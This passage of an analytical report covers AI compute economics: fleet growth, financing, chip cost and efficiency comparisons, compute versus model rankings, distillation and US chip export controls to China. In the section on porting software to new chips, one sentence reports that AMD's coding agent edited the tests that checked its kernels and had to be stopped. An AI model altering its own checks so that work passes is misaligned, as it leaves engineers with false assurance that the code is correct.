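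Both growth rates are assumptions based on two or three years of data, and the leaders may already be slowing down. Anthropic plans to double its power in 2027. If its compute grows by a factor a third larger than its power does, as OpenAI's did, its compute would multiply by about 2.7. If the world's stock of compute still tripled, Anthropic's share would fall slightly. Some suppliers have grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is more compute than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

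### How much of the demand is real

Some of the apparent demand for compute will probably never turn into use. Companies that fear a shortage sign contracts for more capacity than they need, which makes the shortage worse and the queues look longer. Some start-ups reserved capacity for a surge of customers that never came, and had to resell it. Announced supply is also unreliable. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says that builders have cancelled many projects and made others much smaller than promised. The start-up Arcee had secured capital and capacity from one partner, but lost the deal because the partner's data centre was late.

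Excess orders could have lengthened queues and even raised rents for a while in 2026, but they did not cause the outages at Anthropic or make OpenAI close a product. Those happened because customers were using the chips. Doubts about excess orders are more serious for the capacity that developers have ordered for 2028 and later.

Anthropic is the clearest case, because its spending commitments exceed its revenue. Once its suppliers have delivered everything, its five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average, according to Tom's Hardware. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic, however, must pay for $252 billion of cloud computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual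 usage", according to a report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $67 billion, so the five deals would cost about one and a half times its annual revenue, down from more than twice in the spring. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) finds that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a bad year, but not a long period of flat revenue while the new capacity arrived. Investors have also doubted the returns on such large investments, and AI-linked shares fell in October as a result, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026).

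Lenders have nevertheless financed the chips, partly because suppliers guarantee the loans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a deal in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Google also backs the rent on data centres that Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading developers soon.

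These guarantees also make it harder to tell how much demand would exist without the suppliers' help. In October, Anthropic, Broadcom and a group of lenders arranged another $63 billion in the same way, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion and would have to find new users for the chips when demand had probably weakened everywhere. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says finding new users would be harder for TPUs than for Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer companies are set up to use TPUs.

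## How much does a more efficient chip help a developer?

A developer that cannot get more power or money can still get more computing by installing better chips. Its output is

output = budget × work done per unit of budget

with the budget in either watts or dollars. To a company short of power, a chip that does twice the work per watt is worth as much as a second grid connection of the same size. So far, though, efficiency has separated the leading developers less than fleet size has, partly because they can rent many of the same chips.

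### Power and chips at OpenAI

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025, a 9.5-fold rise. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later, about 17 times as many. Better chips therefore contributed a factor of

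17 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 1.8

or about a third more computing per watt each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fifth of the growth. The other four fifths came from using more power.

The 1.8 refers to peak arithmetic speed, not to tokens. It also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bills, gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 instead of about 385,000, and 1.64 million a year later. On that estimate, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025, no faster than its power, so better chips added almost nothing that year. The error ranges overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the two-year factor than for either year alone.

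### What an hour of computing costs

The cost of a unit of useful computing is

(purchase cost ÷ lifetime + electricity + operation) ÷ useful work done

where the purchase cost includes the chip's share of the building and the network. Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000 in all, $35,000 of it for the chip itself, and lasts five years. Electricity and operation cost 20 cents an hour each, and the chip reaches 40% of its peak speed on average. An hour then costs $1.54. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

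| Change | Effect on the cost of useful work |
|---|---|
| The supplier's gross margin is 50% instead of 75% | −26% |
| The chip reaches 60% of its peak speed instead of 40% | −33% |
| The chip lasts three years instead of five | +49% |
| The chip uses half as much electricity | −6% |

In round numbers, a buyer pays four times what a chip costs to make if the maker's profit margin is 75%, and twice the cost if the margin is 50%. The higher figure is close to Nvidia's actual margin, which *The Processor Battle*, by grilloinsights, puts in the mid-70s. A somewhat slower chip can therefore be cheaper if its maker accepts less profit.

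Electricity is a small part of real bills too. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimate that a GB300 costs its owner $2.36 an hour. It draws about 2.55 kilowatts from the grid, which costs about 20 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the power draw would save only about 10 cents an hour, but it would let a company with a fixed grid connection run twice as many chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that OpenAI designed its own chip to do more work per watt because the company is short of data-centre power rather than money.

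Better software can increase the useful work a developer gets from its chips as much as a new chip does. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) found that training a model the size of GPT-3 on H100s became 57% faster during 2024 with the same hardware, rising from 34% to 54% of peak speed. That is nearly the 1.6-fold speed-up that a GB200 needed to justify its higher cost. In mid-2025 nobody was running the largest training jobs on GB200s, because the machines were unreliable and their software was immature.

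Owners keep old chips running when chips are scarce, because somebody will rent them. But if power is the scarce resource, every old chip uses electricity that could run a better one. A megawatt of GB200s has about 75% more peak speed than a megawatt of H100s, so an owner who has no spare power may benefit from retiring H100s that still work.

### Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compared

No independent test covers all four companies' current chips. The best known is MLPerf, which the consortium MLCommons runs under common rules. Google entered its sixth-generation TPU in April 2025 but did not enter its current one, Ironwood, in version 6.0 of the inference test a year later, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Amazon is not among the participants listed in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*. AMD took part but, according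 to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1, the model on which Nvidia presented its records.

SemiAnalysis's *AgentX* test (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) comes closer to real use. It replays, on Nvidia and AMD chips, the pattern of requests recorded in 393 coding sessions with Claude Code. The August 2026 results vary enormously from model to model.

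| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 per dollar until a software update on August 21 put the B200 ahead |
| Kimi K3 | The MI355X beat Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 machine per dollar at response times of 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia was up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens a second with open-source software, but AMD led in part of the range with its own |
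| Qwen3.5 397B | Nvidia was over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second |
| MiniMax M3 | Nvidia was far ahead |

The chips are the same in every row, so most of this spread must come from software and from how well each model suits it. For example, the MI355X has one and a half times the B200's memory, but AMD's software lacked a function for copying many pieces of KV cache to the server's ordinary memory at once. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* points out that this gap would not appear on any specification sheet, though it determines whether that memory is usable on long agent sessions.

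Peak speed is just as poor a guide. Blackwell chips such as the B300 have roughly two and a half times the H100's 8-bit speed, yet on Qwen3.5 a B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100, partly because it could run the model at 4 bits. Memory explains much of the rest. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro loaded, a B300 server had room for 43 million tokens of context and a B200 server for 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on both.

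Vendors usually quote the gain under the most favourable conditions. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, announced that Vera Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues found that this figure applied at about 150 tokens a second, against a GB200 running year-old software. Against a GB300 with current software, Rubin did about twice as much work per megawatt at up to 100 tokens a second and four times as much at 200. A Rubin chip also costs its owner $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200, so its tokens were only about 1.5 times cheaper at ordinary speeds and 3 times cheaper at 200 tokens a second. Even these comparisons rely on CoreWeave's measurements of a pre-production Rubin machine. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives a best-case gain of 3.7 times over the GB300 in September's official round.

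Outsiders have to rely on specifications and cost estimates to assess TPUs and Trainium. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt provides about 1,009 H100 equivalents in Google's TPU fleet, 945 in a typical mix of Nvidia chips and 754 with Amazon's Trainium2. Google has a clearer advantage on cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that its seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has similar arithmetic speed.

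In 2025, Anthropic paid about 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing, but by the end of the year it had around three quarters as much power. One possible explanation is cheaper chips, since TPUs and Trainium made up much of Anthropic's fleet. Another is that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and had not yet paid for much use of it.

### Chips that developers design themselves

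OpenAI, a newcomer to chip design, reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that its Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 when serving three open models at full load. The figures are OpenAI's own and count only the chip's rated power, not the whole system's.

Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. They rate Jalapeño ahead of Vera Rubin per megawatt and about level with it per dollar, even though Jalapeño was not yet using speculative decoding and Rubin was. Part of the cost advantage comes from Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on the chip, charging a lower margin than Nvidia. But the tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens instead of long agent sessions, and the models were no longer the newest. Production will grow slowly during 2027, and most of the output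 will come near the end of the year.

OpenAI still needs other suppliers because its Jalapeño chip is not designed for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). A large budget doesn't guarantee a good chip either. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own chips for much longer and made little progress. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was also looking to start designing chips.

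### The cost of moving software

Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is CUDA, the ready-made code and tools that programmers use to run software on its chips. To run a model well on another company's chips, engineers have to write new kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation, and check that the answers are still right. Developers who stay with Nvidia sometimes have to do this work too. According to Ibarra and colleagues, kernels for the H100's generation do not run on Blackwell at all. Blackwell kernels can run on Rubin, but Feynman, the generation after Rubin, will need many new ones.

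AI has made it much faster to adapt software to a new chip. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three unfamiliar models running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one of them, the agent's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Tom Brown used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software working on AMD hardware.

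However, getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run correctly. Until March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 answered almost no questions correctly on a school mathematics test when it was spread over AMD servers in one particular way. In another case, AMD's software produced fluent but wrong text at certain batch sizes. AMD also had to stop its coding agent from editing the tests that checked its kernels. Using more agents requires more chips to test their code on, and AMD's engineers complain that they have too few. Automation therefore reduces the labour of switching but uses more compute.

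The largest buyers can most easily bear the expense of switching chips. A 10% saving on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 would have paid for 1,600 engineers at $1 million each. The same percentage saving on a $16 million bill would pay for one or two. Researchers with small budgets have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the chip mentions it tracks in AI papers.

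### Who keeps the gain

A developer that rents chips pays a price that reflects their performance. In an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey cited by Epoch AI, an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and a GB200 for $3.30. Since a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e by peak speed, renters paid $1.30 an hour per H100e for either chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a GB200 costs about 73 cents an hour per H100e, compared with $1.17 for an H100. Measured by peak speed, the owners therefore kept the whole gain. Renters who served models still benefited, because the newer chip's memory and 4-bit arithmetic raise its output by more than the increase in peak speed.

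Google owns its chips and pays no cloud company's margin. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's cost at less than $1 per H100e-hour, when large customers elsewhere paid $1.30 to $1.60. But every TPU DeepMind uses is one Google cannot rent out, so its true cost is the rent Google gives up. Google also passes some of the efficiency on to a competitor through its sales to Anthropic. Wccftech's *AMD’s Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer* quotes a statement that Anthropic expects multiple gigawatts of new TPUs to start running from 2027.

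Large customers can bargain for lower prices by buying from several suppliers. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar gives "pricing discipline" as one reason for OpenAI to do this. Air Street Press counts 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 gigawatts of AMD and Broadcom chips in OpenAI's contracts with disclosed power figures, though most of that capacity does not exist yet. AMD has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD has also offered OpenAI and Meta rebates in its own shares. If they buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares could be worth about 105% of what they paid for the chips. A discount of that size would outweigh most differences in efficiency.

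Google has the strongest case for a lasting advantage from efficient chips. If its TPUs cost 44% less to run, a given budget buys 1.8 times as many chip-hours. Performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so chips would ordinarily take about 18 months to improve that much. Yet OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, a rate at which compute grows 1.8-fold in only five months. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had slightly less compute than OpenAI, which rented mostly Nvidia chips.

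Leads that come from a single chip design have been shorter. Jalapeño clearly beat Blackwell in August 2026, but Rubin, which was about as good as Jalapeño per dollar, was already reaching customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples of its chip. Efficiency is worth most to a developer that cannot expand its data centres. If a company is limited to 1.9 gigawatts, switching to chips that do 1.8 times the work per watt adds as much computing power as another 1.5 gigawatts of data centres with the old chips.

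## Do developers with more compute build better models?

A tenfold advantage in compute is very hard for a rival to overcome, but a twofold or threefold advantage often is not. At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most compute had amounts within a factor of three of each other, and their order in model rankings changed several times in the following year.

In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI had already identified more than 8 gigawatts for itself and planned to reach 30 by 2030. Its argument was largely commercial. It called compute "a product constraint" because a company that runs short can't serve its customers properly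 or add features.

Anthropic also says in its prospectus that building and running leading models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company warns in the revised version that its models may stop being competitive if it cannot get enough compute or fails to direct that compute to the right work.

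Both companies had reasons to say this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to investors just after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, and while critics were calling OpenAI's building programme too expensive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and companies list every serious risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

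### How compute can improve models

A developer with more compute can test more ideas, train larger models and serve more customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, which is consistent with the small share that final training runs use. If one idea in 50 works, a developer that can run 500 tests a year will find about ten improvements, while one that can run 50 will find about one, unless its researchers are much better at choosing what to test.

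Better models then bring in money for more compute. Anthropic's draft prospectus says new releases drive usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Customers move to new models quickly, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* says that usage helps developers improve their models and the largest buyers of compute get discounts.

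The same loop can work against a developer. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, while its spending on compute kept rising. The blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to several Claude models that customers disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI. A developer whose models disappoint can lose sales within months but still has to pay for its chips.

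Some improvements are also worth more to developers with large budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. To reach a fairly poor loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times less. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the LSTM and C^(−β) for the transformer, the saving is proportional to

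C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute the LSTM would need. If α were three quarters of β, multiplying C by 10,000 would make the saving ten times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing model size against training data, both of which help more in larger runs. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving may have been about 20-fold. Most later refinements to the transformer each saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, usually less than half.

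A developer with a small budget can therefore gain much less than a large developer from the same published algorithm. It may also overlook a good idea because it looks unremarkable in small tests. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and small errors in the measured exponents grow when extrapolated so far. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

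### What a lead in compute is worth

The best statistical evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

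The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's own methods, or "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever makes one model better or worse than the others from the same company.

Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Over that time, the training compute of the best model rose almost 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while methods that all developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

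That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A 5,000-fold increase in compute over two years will outweigh almost anything else, but rivals at any one time differ far less in compute. The fitted equation predicts that if one developer's model scores 50%, a rival with ten times the training compute should score about 69%. A rival with one and a half times the compute, roughly OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025, should score 53%.

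Other differences between models are much larger than that. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release date. Part of this spread is probably error, because the compute figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates. Even so, a developer with 50% more compute than its rival could easily lose that advantage by training one inefficient model. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. The study excludes reasoning models, whose results also depend on how long they reason before answering.

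*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even very large leads in compute will eventually matter little. Suppose two developers start level, and better chips and algorithms make each dollar of training 4.5 times as effective every year. One developer keeps its spending constant while the other triples it annually. If a model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is effective training compute and the exponent comes from a well-known study of scaling, the gap between the two developers' losses grows to about a fifth of the original loss after three years and then shrinks. After ten years the gap is 8% of the original loss, although the leader is by then spending 59,000 times as much as the other developer.

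*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes the same three researchers, shows that this result depends on the measure. It proves that the gap must disappear on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap lasts unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute, C (more slowly than log log C).

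With the same exponent, ten times the training compute reduces errors by about 30%. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.7% raises that to 50%. On a single step, the same reduction raises the success rate only from 99% to 99.3%, which few customers would notice. More compute is therefore worth most to developers who sell agents for long tasks.

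### Fleets and rankings in 2026

In November 2026, the three developers with the most compute had the three best models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Neon third on its Intelligence Index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's model ranked below Anthropic's even though Google DeepMind probably had more compute.

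The table compares the five developers' places by estimated compute in December 2025 with their places in three Artificial Analysis rankings, leaving out all other developers. The January ranking comes from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and the September one from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Developer | Compute | January | 4 September | 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
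| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 or 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 or 5 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 |

If every ranking were equally likely regardless of compute, the three developers with the most compute would take the top three places one time in ten. The November result is therefore weak evidence that compute matters, and it depends on the date. The rank correlation between compute and model quality, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.2 in September and between 0.6 and 0.9 in November.

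Google accounts for most of the change. In early September its best model was in tenth place, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and two Chinese developers with far less compute ranked above it. Its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, was still in testing. By 30 September, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis again listed Google among the top three. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the index until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65 points. Google's compute cannot have changed nearly as much in those weeks as its ranking did.

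GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led it for much more than three months. Chip orders take longer than that to arrive, so most changes in the lead must have had other immediate causes, such as release dates, new methods or a successful training run.

SpaceXAI and Meta trailed in November despite their large fleets, but both also had less compute than the three leaders, so they are not clear exceptions. Their results look worse beside those of much smaller developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July, according to Artificial Analysis.

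There is some evidence that SpaceXAI used its chips poorly. Epoch AI suspects that SpaceXAI used compute inefficiently to build Grok 3 and Grok 4. SpaceX then rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, which suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX's researchers. Meta's AI laboratory used less than half of the company's chips, so it had less compute than the company's total suggests. Meta still passed Google for a time in September.

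### Anthropic and the direction of cause

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with less computing power. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's. For 2026, Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion, while OpenAI expects its own to be $35 billion, according to Mint. These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud companies as revenue, whereas OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share. Revenue also depends on products and prices, not just the quality of the models. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, but fewer than 100 million pay for a subscription.

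Anthropic may not have had less compute for research, because customers take up a smaller share of its compute than of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's chips were divided at the end of 2025 as its spending was in the first half of 2026, each company had about 870,000 H100e left for research and development:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million × 50% ≈ 870,000
- Anthropic: 1.19 million × 73% ≈ 870,000

The calculation combines figures from different periods and treats shares of spending as shares of chips, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. But it shows that comparing whole fleets, as OpenAI's memo does, may reveal little about the compute available for building better models.

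Success also helps developers get more compute, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April 2026, according to Kim, and its largest contracts with Amazon and SpaceX came after that. At the end of 2026, Anthropic will therefore have both a strong chip fleet and strong models, but its good models came first and helped pay for the new chips. Confident investors also complicate the comparison, because their money pays for both chips and researchers.

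Controlled experiments, such as those of Kaplan and colleagues, provide the clearest evidence that compute itself improves models, because they use the same methods with different amounts of compute. They show that a developer would do better with more compute than with less, but they cannot show that it will beat a rival with different methods. A good test of that would need developers whose supply of compute changed for reasons unrelated to their models, such as a delayed data centre or a ban on chip sales.

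### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

The gap in compute spending between the leaders and many smaller developers is much wider than the gaps among the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways smaller developers could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each helps them catch up only to the extent that it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

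A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the KV cache and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But larger developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after allowing for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute, and the original transformer needed little. OpenAI and Google may therefore have made them more because they employed the best researchers than because they had more compute.

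Developers can copy a new kind of model faster than they can invent one. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, it revealed few details. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system with about half the training compute, though the team's system scored 80 on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of its very rough guess for o1.

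However, the copier still has to find out which details matter and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader makes further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Leaders can copy as well, particularly when smaller developers publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI doubts that any extra benefit small developers get from copying, compared with large ones, is enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

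Distillation is more promising because the leader has already spent the compute to develop the ability that the smaller developer wants. In the original method, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Customers usually see only the teacher's text, but training on text works too. DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family on 800,000 examples from R1. These contained about 4 billion tokens, a 2,500th of the 10 trillion in the training example near the start. The table compares the students with their teacher on two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH) and on GPQA-Diamond's science questions.

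| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Without distillation, a model would need several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA-Diamond, and at least hundreds of times as much on MATH. These figures exclude the compute Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen models, and they cover only the narrow skills that the examples taught.

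There is little evidence on broader ability, and it suggests smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to have several times as many weights as GPT-5 mini, and people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. OpenAI's mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that test recall of facts.

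Distillation also leaves the smaller developer dependent on the leader, which can keep its best model private or sell it only to chosen customers. To reason well in many different settings, a model has to learn from its own attempts as well as from the leader's examples, and this reinforcement learning takes compute. Distillation still seems to be common. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other developers training on Claude's answers.

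Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cut the gap to about threefold, the equation from Mertens and colleagues would give the leader a score of 60%, instead of 69%, on a test where the follower scored 50%. Threefold is about the gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI, two of the leading American developers. A follower that close could overtake the leader with a good model, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely unless the follower makes its own breakthrough, and describes its evidence as limited.

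### Talent, data and focus

Good researchers matter partly because training runs are so expensive. Morningstar points out that small changes to a run can make a large difference to the model, and that developers see the result only after they have used the compute. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that any run may fail. If half of a developer's runs would otherwise fail, a team that prevents those failures in effect doubles the training budget. But researchers also want to work where they can run large experiments, so a developer with few chips struggles to hire and keep them.

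Data can matter as much as the differences in compute among the leading developers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which one carefully filtered set of web text reportedly made training ten times as efficient, while most older sets were within a factor of three of each other. Filtering takes compute too, but a developer that finds a good method can reuse it for every model. Developers with many customers also have records of real work that others cannot buy.

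Anthropic's focus may best explain its success. It concentrated on writing code and operating other software, while OpenAI also worked on images, voice and video. Mint reports that on MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best model OpenAI had released by the autumn scored below one that Anthropic had released in July. If a developer has two thirds of a rival's compute but devotes twice as large a share to programming, it has a third more compute for programming than the rival. With a tenth of the rival's compute, it would need to devote more than ten times as large a share, which is possible only if the rival gives programming less than a tenth of its own compute.

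## Have chip export controls kept Chinese developers behind?

Export controls have probably kept Chinese developers several months behind American ones, though the gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between the models. The controls are the closest thing to an experiment on how computing power affects AI leadership, but the results are hard to interpret because the US government repeatedly changed the rules, Chinese companies found ways around them, and the Chinese government turned away some of the chips that the US was willing to sell.

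### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. As Jordamøn recounts in *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026), the Biden administration tightened the rules every year after that, partly to cover chips modified to stay just under the limits.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. The Trump administration stopped its sale in the spring of 2025 and allowed it again that summer. Beijing then warned companies not to buy it, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

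The stronger H200 went through a similar cycle. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case instead of normally refusing them. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to US customers. Chinese customs officers received orders to block the chips the same month. Some sales went ahead later. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them without giving a reason, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter.

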